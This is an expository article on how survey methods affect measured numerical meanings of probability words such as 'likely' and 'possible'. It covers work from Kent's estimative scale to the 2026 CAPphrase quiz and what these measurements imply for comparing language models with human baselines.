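# How survey methods shape what people seem to mean by words, and what that does to comparisons with AI models

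## How have researchers measured what people mean by "likely"?

Probability phrases, such as "likely", "possible" or "almost certain", convey how likely something is. Doctors use them to describe side effects and intelligence analysts use them to describe threats, usually without giving a number. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people to turn these phrases into percentages. The answers vary from person to person and can also depend on how the researcher asks the question. This variation now matters to AI researchers, who judge language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) partly by how close the models' percentages are to the human ones.

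### Kent's scale and its readers

In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates, part of the US Central Intelligence Agency, told policymakers in a paper that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his staff had understood the odds to be far lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that this disagreement within the Board was perhaps more disturbing than the misunderstanding with its readers.

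Kent and a fellow Board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first picked eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but they dropped this scheme. The evidence behind an intelligence estimate could not support eleven grades of likelihood, and no reader would have inferred those grades from the words. Their next version started from the numbers instead of the phrases and had five bands.

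| Phrase | Centre | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent allowed synonyms within the bands, grouping "likely" with "probable", "highly likely" with "almost certain", and "unlikely" with "probably not". He gave "possible" no number because he wanted to keep it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and for which nobody could give odds. He also forbade adjectives in front of it, which would have removed "serious possibility" from the estimates. No phrase on the scale covers a 15% chance, and Kent's note to readers explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four, although the chart centres that band on 30%.

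A scale like this prescribes what writers should mean, and many of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", disliked it. One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a false precision. Kent admitted they were right that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer has chosen the word. According to an introductory note that the CIA later attached to Kent's essay, his efforts "did not prevail".

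The article that followed Kent's in the same journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey of whether readers already shared such a scale. Wark had 240 intelligence analysts choose a multiple of ten from 0 to 100 for each of 41 expressions, while 63 policy officers answered a shorter version. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people came within ten points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of the analysts within ten points of their most common answer, 70. "Possibly" failed with 53%. "Serious possibility" also failed, and the analysts' answers for it formed two separate peaks. The policy officers tended to give lower figures than the analysts, as the chairman had in 1951, but their most common answer for "serious possibility" was higher, at 70 compared with 60.

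NATO intelligence analysts later ran a much smaller test that became far better known. They gave 23 officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, a set of sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase. One read "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia"; others used "it is almost certain" or "we believe" instead. Each officer wrote down the percentage they would assign to the statement if they read it in an intelligence article. More than a decade after Kent's essay, decision analysts working for the US Defense Department published the answers as a chart, with one dot per officer and Kent's ranges shaded behind the dots. The officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. They agreed on a few phrases, above all "better than even", but their answers varied widely on most of the others.

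The sample was only twenty-three people, and every sentence concerned an event on which a NATO officer probably had an opinion. Some of the scatter, and some of the distance from Kent's ranges, may come from different views of Soviet intentions rather than from how the officers understood the phrases. Still, they were experienced readers of intelligence who were familiar with the ranges Kent had proposed, and their answers show no sign that they used them. Most of the online surveys described below borrowed the chart's list of phrases.

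### The translation task

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from the translation task, in which respondents give one number from 0 to 100 for each probability phrase. The researcher draws up a list of phrases, commonly between a dozen and fifty, and presents each one either in a sentence, as with the NATO analysts, or on its own. Respondents work through the list in a fixed or shuffled order, and either type any number or pick one from a set of steps. The researcher then discards unusable answers and summarises the rest phrase by phrase. There is no correct answer, and the "meaning" of a phrase is a summary of the numbers people gave for it.

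Researchers usually summarize the answers with a median and an interquartile range. Suppose nine people give these numbers for "likely": 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 70, 75, 80, 90. The median is the middle answer in the sorted list, which is 70. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from a quarter of the way up the list to three quarters of the way up, which here is 65 to 75. If the ninth person had misread the phrase as "unlikely" and typed 10 instead of 90, the mean would drop from about 72 to about 63, but the median would stay at 70. This resistance to stray answers is the main reason to prefer medians when people fill in a survey quickly and unsupervised.

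A narrow interquartile range means that people agree with one another, but it doesn't show how precise the word is for any one of them. Someone might accept "likely" for anything from 55% to 90% and still type 70 because the task allows only one number. To capture one person's whole range, researchers have to ask many more questions and draw a membership function, a curve that shows how well that person thinks a phrase fits each probability from 0 to 1. Few of the large data sets contain data like this.

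### The data sets

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) is one of two standard references that pool earlier work. It collected the average answers for 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts, the averages for most expressions differed only modestly between them. Mosteller and Youtz therefore thought the expressions might be suitable for codification, meaning official definitions of the kind Kent had wanted.

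Mosteller and Youtz added the survey of the science writers themselves. According to the archived data file, *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006), they approached all 637 US and Canadian members of the National Association of Science Writers and got 238 replies. Each writer gave a percentage for every expression and then guessed the upper and lower limits that readers would set for it. The second question was unusual, and it was a good one because Kent's trouble had started with writers who assumed that readers had the same odds in mind.

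The variation was more modest for some phrases than for others. *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (Spedden and Ryan, 1992) lists Mosteller and Youtz's figures study by study. Averages for "probable" run from 62 to 80 across ten studies, and those for "possible" from 27 to 55 across nine. Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception, with distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had already written that some speakers use it for anything that is not ruled out, whatever its odds, while others use it for a low probability, somewhere below 40% or 30% or 20%.

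An average is a poor summary of what people mean by a word like "possible." Spedden and Ryan asked 76 graduate students of health management to rate a chemical that scientists had classified as a "possible" human carcinogen, on a scale from 0 (definitely does not cause cancer) to 100 (definitely does). The mean was 43, but only three of the 76 gave an answer between 31 and 49. About a third said 50, and the rest were spread out on either side.

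*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) is the newer synthesis, a meta-analysis that statistically pools published results. It covers 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 that had usable figures, and the 35 expressions that appeared in at least four of them. Samples ranged from 11 to 683 people. Eleven studies surveyed students and only one surveyed patients, although seven used a medical setting. For each expression, Vogel and colleagues calculated a weighted mean under a random-effects model, which assumes that the true average differs from study to study and estimates the centre of those averages. The means rise in fairly even steps from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite".

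Vogel and colleagues found that for 29 of the 35 expressions, including "likely", which had results from 18 studies, the studies disagreed by more than sampling error would explain. Their description of an across-study consensus therefore needs some caution. The meta-analysis also isn't fully independent support for Mosteller and Youtz, because at least four of the older studies appear in both collections.

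The chart of the NATO officers' answers inspired a series of online polls. In 2015 a Reddit user called zonination posted the phrases to r/samplesize, a forum where people volunteer to answer each other's surveys. Briggs's *What People Think Probability Words Mean* gives the question as "What [probability/number] would you assign to the phrase [phrase]?" Lifehacker counted 46 respondents, while later descriptions give 48. The answers broadly matched those of the NATO officers, and zonination wrote in *Perceptions of Probability and Numbers*, the page that accompanies the data, of being "super happy when they matched up".

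Briggs, a statistician, objects to the whole exercise because people who read "highly unlikely" without context will think of some example, perhaps the last time they used the phrase, and their number will depend on it. The researcher never learns what the example was. In the NATO test, everyone at least had the same invasion in mind.

Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, repeated the exercise in 2019 with 17 phrases and 123 social media contacts, most of them undergraduates. The median for "likely" was 70, with the middle half of the answers between 65 and 75. Answers for "unlikely" varied more, with a median of 20 and the middle half between 10 and 30. For "about even", the middle half of the answers were all 50.

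Fagen-Ulmschneider also noticed that 1,795 of the 2,091 answers, or 85.8%, ended in 0 or 5. Only 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 do, so chance alone would have produced about 21%. People treat the 101-point scale as if it had about twenty steps. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that in the larger quiz described below, more than half of the answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one in five participants rounded every answer. Rounding makes small differences between surveys hard to interpret. A median will usually be a multiple of 5, and a small shift in opinion can move it to the next one, so two surveys that put "likely" at 70 and at 75 differ by the smallest amount that most respondents express.

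The next survey was more than ten times as large. Michael Mauboussin, an investment researcher, and his son Andrew, a data scientist, wanted a bigger sample that included people from outside intelligence and science. About 1,700 people had taken part when they published Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* The online survey stayed open, and Quartz, in *Here's a handy tool to help you talk about probability*, soon put the number at close to 2,000. The Mauboussins asked about frequency: if an event is likely to happen, what percentage of the time would you expect it to happen? *Words of estimative probability*, by Collins, reports that nine in ten answers fell between 55 and 90 for "likely", and between 20 and 80 for "real possibility". Women tended to give higher numbers than men.

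The range from 55 to 90 holds 90% of the answers, while Fagen-Ulmschneider's range from 65 to 75 holds 50%, so their widths aren't directly comparable. Charts and press reports mix these two kinds of range, and a reader who misses the difference will conclude that one group was far more divided than the other.

By far the largest open collection is CAPphrase (Comparative and Absolute Probability phrases), which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski released in 2026. *CAPphrase* describes an online quiz in two parts. Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the one in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. They then typed a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, in an order shuffled for each person. They could also add their age band, education, country and English-language background. Kucharski could therefore check the effect of order and compare people's choices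 with their own numbers, which no earlier poll allowed on this scale.

TidyTuesday, a weekly data analysis exercise, then shared the data as *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, summarised the answers of all 5,174 participants. "Likely" has a median of 75, and the middle 80% of answers run from 60 to 85. "Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of the 19 phrases, with a median of 60 and a middle 80% from 25 to 80. British intelligence officially defines that phrase as a 40–50% chance, so the median answer is above the official range.

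Thimons's count includes every participant for every phrase, so it keeps the extreme answers that Kucharski removes before analysis. Kucharski suspects that some of these come from people misreading a phrase, for instance "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". The extreme answers may well explain why the mean for "highly unlikely" is 9, nearly double the median of 5.

The five thousand participants came across a quiz about probability words and chose to take it, so they were not a random sample. Of those who named a country, more than three quarters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Most spoke English as their first language, and Thimons describes them as highly educated. A sample this large gives a very precise estimate of how such volunteers answer, but little evidence of whether other people would answer the same way.

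| Data set | Who answered | Task | Result for "likely" or nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wark | 240 analysts, 63 policy officers | Steps of 10, mostly without a sentence | Most common answer 70 |
| NATO test | 23 officers | Phrase in a sentence about an invasion | Wide scatter for most phrases |
| Mosteller and Youtz | 20 studies, mainly students and medical staff | Various | Averages for "probable" from 62 to 80 |
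| Reddit poll | 46 or 48 forum users | Bare phrase | Broadly as in the NATO test |
| Fagen-Ulmschneider | 123 social media contacts | 17 phrases | Median 70, middle 50% from 65 to 75 |
| Mauboussin and Mauboussin | About 1,700 online volunteers | "What percentage of the time?" | Middle 90% from 55 to 90 |
| Vogel and colleagues | 21 studies, half of them with students | Various, half without context | Averages differ between studies |
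| Kucharski | 5,174 online volunteers | Bare phrase, shuffled order | Median 75, middle 80% from 60 to 85 |

### What holds from one survey to the next

The most dependable result is the order of the phrases. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* compared its averages for seven expressions with those of an earlier study and found the same ranking but different numbers. The order is less dependable for phrases with similar meanings. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* found no numerical difference between phrases built on "likely" and phrases built on "probable", and the median estimate from CAPphrase participants was the same for both words.

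Some of the numbers have hardly changed either. Wark's analysts in the 1960s, Fagen-Ulmschneider's contacts in 2019 and Kucharski's volunteers in 2026 all put "unlikely" at 20, "better than even" at 60 and "highly likely" at 90. Wark's figures are the most common answers, and the other two sets are medians. Kent had set "unlikely" at 25 or 30, higher than all three groups did.

In 1990, Mosteller and Youtz proposed that a word such as "very" moves a phrase roughly half of the remaining way to its end of the scale. This rule also fits the CAPphrase data closely. The mean for "likely" is 72.6, and halfway from there to 100 is 86.3. The participants' mean for "highly likely" was 85.3. The mean for "unlikely" is 19, so the rule predicts 9.5 for "highly unlikely", and the observed mean was 9.2.

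People also agree most closely at the top of the scale and at its exact middle. In CAPphrase, the middle 80% of answers for "almost certain" lie between 90% and 99%, and for "about even" the middle 80% are all 50%. Means can mislead at the ends of the scale, because a stray answer can only pull them inwards. This may partly explain why "impossible" averages 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's collection and 7% in Vogel and colleagues'.

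People still disagree about phrases that express possibility as much as they did in 1951, when Kent's colleagues gave answers from 20% to 80% for "serious possibility". The middle of the Mauboussins' data, nine in ten answers, spanned the same range for "real possibility", and the CAPphrase volunteers' answers spanned a similar range for "realistic possibility". In CAPphrase, "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" each have a median of 40%, with wide disagreement, whereas Wark's analysts most often answered 50% for "could", "may" and "might".

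People interpret "likely" more consistently than many other probability words. They typically take it to mean a 70% or 75% chance, and almost everyone puts it above 50%. But the exact average depends on the study, and individual readers can easily differ by 20 percentage points. The systematic review *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* found only five phrases that both patients and health staff interpreted reliably.

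### Why AI researchers need a human baseline

"Likely" has no official percentage against which to check a language model's answer, because the word means whatever its speakers use it to mean. A researcher who wants to know whether a model interprets the word as people do therefore needs a human baseline, a set of people's answers to compare with the model's. Surveys like those above are the obvious source, since several are free to download and already in numerical form. The choice of survey affects the result. A model that answered 62 for "probable" would match the lowest of the ten study averages that Spedden and Ryan list and miss the highest by 18 points.

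A baseline can also misrepresent what people mean in three main ways. First, people's answers can depend on how and where they are asked. Researchers call the whole procedure for getting an answer the elicitation, which includes the wording, the answer format, the order of the items and the surroundings. The NATO officers read a sentence about an invasion, the Reddit users saw a phrase on its own, and the Mauboussins' respondents answered a question about how often something happens. If such differences alone change the measured meaning of a word, the change is an elicitation effect.

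Second, all of these surveys collect reported meaning, which is what people say a word means when someone asks them. This may differ from meaning in use, which is what the word conveys in ordinary speech and writing. The text that language models learn from mostly shows words in use.

The third is the choice of respondents. Most of the answers came from students, medical staff, intelligence officers and English-speaking volunteers interested in probability quizzes, whereas the more than a billion people who now use AI systems come from a much wider range of backgrounds.

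## Does the form of the question change the answer?

In a translation task, each person gives one number per phrase. In other tasks, people give a range, a lower limit or an outcome, and the results can differ from translation results by much more than translation surveys differ from each other.

### One curve and the numbers inside it

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, asked whether a curve could describe a vague word better than a number does. They used a curve called a membership function, μ, which shows how well a phrase describes each probability p for a given person. Both p and μ(p) range from 0 to 1. If μ(p) = 0, the phrase does not describe p at all. If μ(p) = 1, it describes p perfectly, and values in between indicate partial fit. The values of μ(p) are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1.

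Take an invented respondent for whom "likely" doesn't fit at 50% or below, fits perfectly at 70%, and then fits less and less well up to 100%, where only "certain" will do. With straight lines between these points, the curve is:

- μ(p) = (p − 0.50) / 0.20 for p from 0.50 to 0.70
- μ(p) = (1.00 − p) / 0.30 for p from 0.70 to 1.00
- μ(p) = 0 for every other p

The best single number is the peak, 70%. A respondent who instead averages all the probabilities the word covers, weighting each by how well the word fits it, will give the centre of the area under the curve. For a triangle, this is the average of the three corners, (50 + 70 + 100) / 3, or about 73%.

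The range of chances that the person would call "likely" depends on how good a fit they require. If a fit of 0.5 is enough, the range is 60–85%. It narrows to 66–76% if they require 0.8, and widens to 54–94% if they require only 0.2. The threshold, meaning the lowest chance at which the person would call an event likely, is the bottom of that range.

The answer also depends on which other phrases are available. Suppose this person's curve for "very likely" starts at 70% and peaks at 85%. It crosses their curve for "likely" at 80%, where both phrases have a fit of 0.67. With both phrases available, the person will stop saying "likely" at 80%, although they would have accepted it up to 85% if it had been the only choice.

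| Question | Reading from the curve | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which number fits "likely" best? | Peak | 70% |
| What chance does it convey on balance? | Centre of the area | 73% |
| Which chances can it describe? | Fit of 0.5 or more | 60–85% |
| How low can the chance be? | Lower end of that range | 60% |
| Which chances does it describe if "very likely" is available? | Same range, cut off where the curves cross | 60–80% |

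The respondent understands the word the same way throughout. A researcher who found 60 in one survey and 70 in another might conclude that the two groups disagreed, when both figures could come from this one curve. Likewise, a threshold of 60 from a language model and a typed answer of 70 from a person could come from the same curve.

### Drawing the curve

Measuring real curves takes a lot of work, and the method affects the results. In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) had 20 graduate students each judge five phrases by more than one method. The researchers showed probabilities without numerals by using pictures of spinners, discs divided into a yellow and a red part, where the share of yellow represented the probability.

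In the direct method, a student saw a phrase above one spinner and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. In the comparison method, the student saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better, and further if the difference was large. Rapoport and colleagues then calculated a curve from all 15 pairings of six probabilities.

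Both methods were reliable. When the students repeated the tasks in another session, usually a day or two later, their new results correlated with the old ones at 0.86 on average, whichever method they had used. The two methods also gave curves of much the same shape, but the direct method gave the higher curve in 52 of 100 cases and the comparison method in only 11. A higher curve means that the phrase fits more probabilities reasonably well, so the direct method made the words look vaguer. Rapoport and colleagues trusted the comparison method more, because its curves agreed somewhat better with the same students' separate ranking of the spinners.

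The shapes of the curves would surprise anyone used to translation tasks. Each student judged either "likely" or "probable" by both methods, which gave 40 curves. Seventeen of these rose to 95%, the highest chance shown, apart from an occasional small dip. On these curves, "likely" or "probable" described a 95% chance better than a 75% chance. Yet in Kucharski's CAPphrase quiz, the middle 80% of answers for "likely" ran only from 60% to 85%. The respondents were different, so the comparison is loose. One possible explanation is that people who have to type numbers for a whole list of phrases save the top of the scale for "almost certain".

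The word "very" also has a different effect in the two kinds of task. In translation tasks, adding it moves the number about half the distance from where it was to the end of the scale. An older proposal from fuzzy set theory, the mathematics of partial membership, is that "very" squares the curve. Squaring leaves the peak where it was and lowers the rest, so the invented respondent's best number for "very likely" would still be 70%, but the acceptable range would narrow from 60–85% to about 64–79%. Rapoport and colleagues found that this kind of model described seven of their students, while a model in which "very" slides the whole curve along the scale described none.

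### Choosing an outcome instead of a number

In all of these tasks, people judge how well a phrase matches a probability. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) instead used a which-outcome task, in which people choose the outcome they would use the phrase to describe. Participants saw a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most were near the middle. Participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours", and another with "certain".

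If "possible" means about 50%, people should choose an outcome near the middle. When the sentence gave the duration as three hours, a separate group of 43 Norwegian psychology students translated "possible" as 52.6% on average and "certain" as 92.1%. Only one of them thought "possible" could mean 10%.

The first experiment had 50 online participants and used three scenarios: the batteries, weight lost on a diet, and jeans that shrink in the wash. Depending on the scenario, 73% to 77% of participants completed the "possible" sentence with the highest value on the chart, and 76% to 80% completed the "certain" sentence with the lowest. Each of these values occurred in only about 5% to 10% of cases.

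Participants could also add a modifier to their number, and most put "at least" with "certain" and "up to" with "possible". The modifier explains the answers for "certain". Every battery in the sample lasted at least 1.5 hours, so "certain" still describes an event with a 100% chance, much as in the translation task, but the event is now lasting 1.5 hours or more rather than exactly 1.5 hours. The answers for "possible" are harder to reconcile with that task. Few batteries reached 3.5 hours under any reading of the sentence, and hardly anyone translates "possible" into a percentage that low.

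People might have picked the extreme values because they were rare and therefore worth mentioning. The next two experiments tested this by changing which values were common.

| Participants | Most common value | Chose the lowest value for "certain" | Chose the highest value for "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 online workers | Middle | 76–80% | 73–77% |
| 59 Norwegian students, in two groups | Highest | 79% | 78% |
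| | Lowest | 90% | 89% |
| 102 British students, in four groups | Lowest, with a second peak at the top | 77% | 54% |
| | Highest, with a second peak at the bottom | 66% | 90% |

Most people still chose the extremes when these were the most common values, so rarity is not the reason. The British students preferred them even more strongly in that case, although the Norwegian students chose the highest value for "possible" less often when it was common (78%) than when it was rare (89%). Each British student saw only one of the two words, so they weren't exaggerating a contrast between them. They showed the same pattern in a scenario about "shmulps", imaginary things with varying numbers of "glomps". The number of glomps has no practical importance, so it is hard to argue that people name the top value because it is the most useful one to know.

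The pattern needs a scale that runs from low to high. In the fourth experiment, 98 British students read about categories, such as a prize car drawn from a stock that was 65% black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. For "possible", 84% of the answers named the most common category, 10% named the rarest, and only about 5% named one in between. A black car, at 65%, is at least roughly in line with the translation figure.

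The fifth experiment replaced the words with numbers. When participants completed a sentence about "around a 50% chance", 92% chose a value in the middle of the range. This is a serious problem for treating translations as definitions, because "possible" and "50%" are near equivalents in the translation task, but people expect different outcomes depending on which one they read.

Juanchich and colleagues consider the objection that the task creates these answers. No single value on the charts was close to certain, so participants who had to name one may have taken the question to be about a minimum. The researchers reply that participants could have chosen the most common value, as most did for "around a 90% chance", and that the effect also appears with "possible", which several values on the chart could have satisfied. They also cite a search of Norwegian texts in which "can" often appeared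 with "up to" and "will" with "at least". Their reply works better for "possible" than for "certain". But even if the objection is right about "certain", it only shows that people read the sentence in a way that made it true, as they do with ordinary sentences.

### How likely is a "likely" amount?

"Likely" has had the most consistent results of any word so far, with medians of 70 or 75 in survey after survey. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a “likely” amount?*, found that people use it differently when it describes a quantity. They ran six studies with 2,228 participants, mostly about the expected cost of a Norwegian road. A bar chart showed the possible costs, with the height of each bar giving its probability.

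In one study, participants labelled four cost ranges as "likely" or "not likely". The narrow range in the centre, from £100 million to £110 million, had a probability of 15%, and 87.5% of participants called it likely. The two tails were slightly more probable, at 17% and 18%, but only 24% and 28% of participants called them likely. The fourth range, a wide one in the centre, had a probability of 42%, and 95% called it likely. Official scales start "likely" at 55% or higher, so none of the four ranges should qualify, yet every participant called at least one of them likely.

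The participants may have misjudged the probabilities. A second group estimated them as numbers and put the narrow central range at 55% on average, more than three times its true value. If the first group made the same mistake, they were using "likely" in its usual sense, for something they wrongly believed had a better than even chance. The mistake was still common in another study, which printed the percentages above the bars. Of the 43 people who proposed the narrow central range as the "likely" cost, only ten gave it the 15% or 16% they could have read off the chart, and most said more than 50%.

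The last study makes this explanation less convincing. In it, 477 participants, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, saw a chart of exam scores for 100 students. Twenty-five students had scored 7, and 65% of participants called a score of 7 likely. Another 25 had scored between 1 and 4, but only 20% of participants called a score in that range likely. Teigen and colleagues also tested whether participants could read the chart. Almost all could say how many students had a given score, and those who answered every test question correctly used "likely" just as the others did.

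Teigen and colleagues conclude that "likely" means a high probability only when there are two outcomes, such as rain or no rain. When there are many, it refers to the typical ones, whatever their probability. Some mixture of this usage and misjudgement probably explains the results. Either way, a figure of 70% or 75% from a translation task is weak evidence of what people understand by "the likely cost" or "a likely rise in sea level".

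### Three measurements of reasonable doubt

If different tasks give different answers about what a word means, one answer might still be the real meaning and the others poor measurements of it. The best test of this idea comes from the law. Criminal courts convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and researchers have often tried to express that standard as a probability of guilt. Dhami (2008) compared three methods of doing so in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*.

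The first was direct rating, in which people state the required probability as a number. It is the counterpart of the translation task.

The second method came from decision theory. Methods of this kind infer the probability from how bad a person thinks each kind of mistake would be, without asking for it directly. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, A the harm of convicting an innocent person and B the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and acquitting risks p × B. Convicting is better when p is greater than A / (A + B). The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If that makes A ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson report in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that legal writers usually cite the round figure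 of 90%.

The third method was the membership function. Dhami and colleagues illustrate it with a juror for whom the standard doesn't fit any probability up to 50%, fits partly from 51% to 89%, fits perfectly at 90%, and doesn't fit anything higher. This curve peaks at 90% and has a spread of 40 points. A direct rating would probably have recorded only the peak.

In Dhami's first experiment, the three methods gave significantly different results, and a person with a strict standard by one method was no more likely than anyone else to have a strict standard by another. Yet all three predicted people's verdicts equally well. In the second experiment, Dhami varied the judge's instructions about reasonable doubt, and only the direct ratings changed significantly. In both experiments, the membership functions showed that a single person accepts a range of values.

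These results are hard to reconcile with a single true threshold that each method measures imperfectly. If the three methods measured the same threshold, their results should correlate with one another. If they were too imprecise to correlate, they should not have predicted the verdicts either. Dhami suggests that the methods may capture different aspects of the concept and recommends using several together.

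In *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2013) asked 113 jury-eligible members of the British public to decide a hypothetical burglary case. The membership function, which had previously tied with direct rating, predicted verdicts better this time. Each method also predicted verdicts independently of the other, which again suggests that they measure different things.

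So perhaps no single reading is "the" meaning of a phrase, and the choice between readings depends on what the researcher wants to know. A typed number is the natural choice for finding out what a reader takes away from a report. The acceptable range is more useful for finding out whether a writer has misused a word, because a 60% chance falls within the range for "likely" on the invented curve above. The threshold matters if someone will act on the word, as a juror does. "Reasonable doubt" is unusual because few people use the phrase outside discussions of trials, and the readings of an everyday word like "likely" may well agree more closely with one another.

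### Order, repetition and contradiction

A person can give two different answers even within a single task. The last of the ten pairs in CAPphrase repeated the first with the two phrases in reverse order, and some participants contradicted their earlier choice. Others made choices that conflicted with the numbers they typed a few minutes later. Kucharski reports that participants disagreed most about phrases in the middle of the scale. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was stronger, whereas nobody thought "almost no chance" was stronger than "will happen".

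We should expect some contradiction if meanings are vague. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled comparisons by assuming that a slightly different value comes to mind each time someone judges the same thing. Suppose a person's values for any phrase have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the average values of two phrases are 10 points apart, this person will contradict themselves about one time in seven when asked to compare the phrases twice. If the averages are 5 points apart, it will happen more than one time in three, and if they are the same, half the time. A high rate of contradiction for near-synonyms therefore doesn't show that people answered carelessly.

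When a pair is repeated in reversed order, someone who always picks the first phrase on the screen will contradict themselves, whatever the words mean. According to the documentation by R for Data Science (2026), the published files list the first phrase, the second phrase and the participant's choice, so anyone who uses the data can check for this habit. Rounding complicates the other comparison. A person may feel that "probable" is slightly stronger than "likely" but type 75 for both, so the analyst has to decide whether a tie counts as a conflict.

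When choices and numbers conflict, there is some reason to prefer the choices. Education researchers who rank students' work by comparing pieces two at a time assume that people are consistent when they compare things but not when they judge them one by one. *Comparative judgement in education research* traces this assumption to Thurstone and gives the example of guessing the weight of a single object. But comparisons give only an order. They can show that "likely" is stronger than "possible", but not whether either is above 50%.

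Using a regression model that accounted for the phrase and the participant, Kucharski found that phrases later in the list received very slightly higher numbers. Each participant saw a different shuffled order, so the effect is spread across all the phrases and hardly changes the CAPphrase averages. In a survey with a fixed order, it would always raise the numbers for the same phrases.

Mosteller and Youtz had already planned for order effects in their survey of science writers. They sorted the expressions into 15 groups and printed two versions of the form. Half the writers received each group in order from high probability to low, and the other half from low to high. The archive stores the answers in 104 files, one for each expression in each version, so researchers can compare the two versions for each expression. Both versions present related phrases already ranked, which shows the writers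 what order to put them in, a weakness that shuffling avoids.

Seeing phrases side by side can lead people to distinguish between them when they otherwise would not. When Teigen and colleagues asked separate groups for the "likely" and the "most likely" cost of the road, the groups gave ranges that averaged £35.5 million and £35.8 million wide. When the same people answered both questions, the "most likely" range shrank to £24.1 million, while the "likely" range stayed at £35.3 million. Nearly every survey of probability phrases presents them as a list, so part of the measured difference between similar phrases may come from seeing them together.

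### When 50 means "I don't know"

Survey researchers have long suspected that some respondents write 50% when they have no idea. A translation task cannot distinguish this from a considered judgement that the chance is one in two. This hardly matters for "about even", which refers to the middle of the scale, but it matters much more for "possible". Kent reserved that word for things to which nobody could attach odds, and a person who uses it that way but has to type a number may well choose 50.

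When Spedden and Ryan asked students about a "possible" carcinogen, about a third answered 50, and very few chose a number just below it. Many of those who answered 50 may have been declining to estimate, but they could also have been rounding or have thought the chance was even. The figure alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Membership functions can distinguish these cases. Someone who takes "possible" to mean about 50% should produce a curve that peaks there. Someone who takes it to mean "I can't say" has no reason to prefer one spinner to another, so their curve should be flat or irregular. Rapoport and colleagues found both kinds. Of the 40 curves for "possible", 22 had a single peak and nine had no interpretable shape, compared with four uninterpretable curves out of 80 for "likely", "probable", "unlikely" and "improbable" together. Asking respondents for the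 lowest and highest numbers they would accept would be a simpler check. Ranges of 45 to 55 and 5 to 95 have the same midpoint, but only the narrower range indicates that the respondent means about 50%.

Until someone separates these answers, an average near 50 for "possible" is a poor target for a language model, because a model could match it exactly without capturing either of the ways people use the word.

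### What survives a change of format

Defenders of the translation task can point out that its main results have survived many changes of procedure. Reagan and colleagues, who found "likely" and "probable" numerically interchangeable, measured 18 expressions in three ways. Their respondents gave the single number that best represented each expression and the range of numbers it could stand for. They also said which expressions suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave highly consistent results. The average ranking of phrases has also held up in studies with different instructions and respondents, and the effect of list position in CAPphrase is tiny.

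This is good evidence for the most common use of these surveys, which is comparing how groups interpret familiar phrases about events that either happen or don't. For that purpose, researchers can usually ask for either a number or a range without much effect on the phrases' ranking or typical values. We can be less confident about "possible", because people disagree about what kind of word it is.

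Two tasks can produce the same group average even when individuals answer them differently. Suppose three people answer 60, 70 and 80 in one task and 65, 80 and 65 in another. Both averages are 70, but the correlation between the tasks is zero, so people who gave higher numbers in the first task didn't tend to give higher numbers in the second. The agreement between group averages in Reagan and colleagues' study therefore can't rule out the kind of disagreement within individuals that Dhami found for "reasonable doubt".

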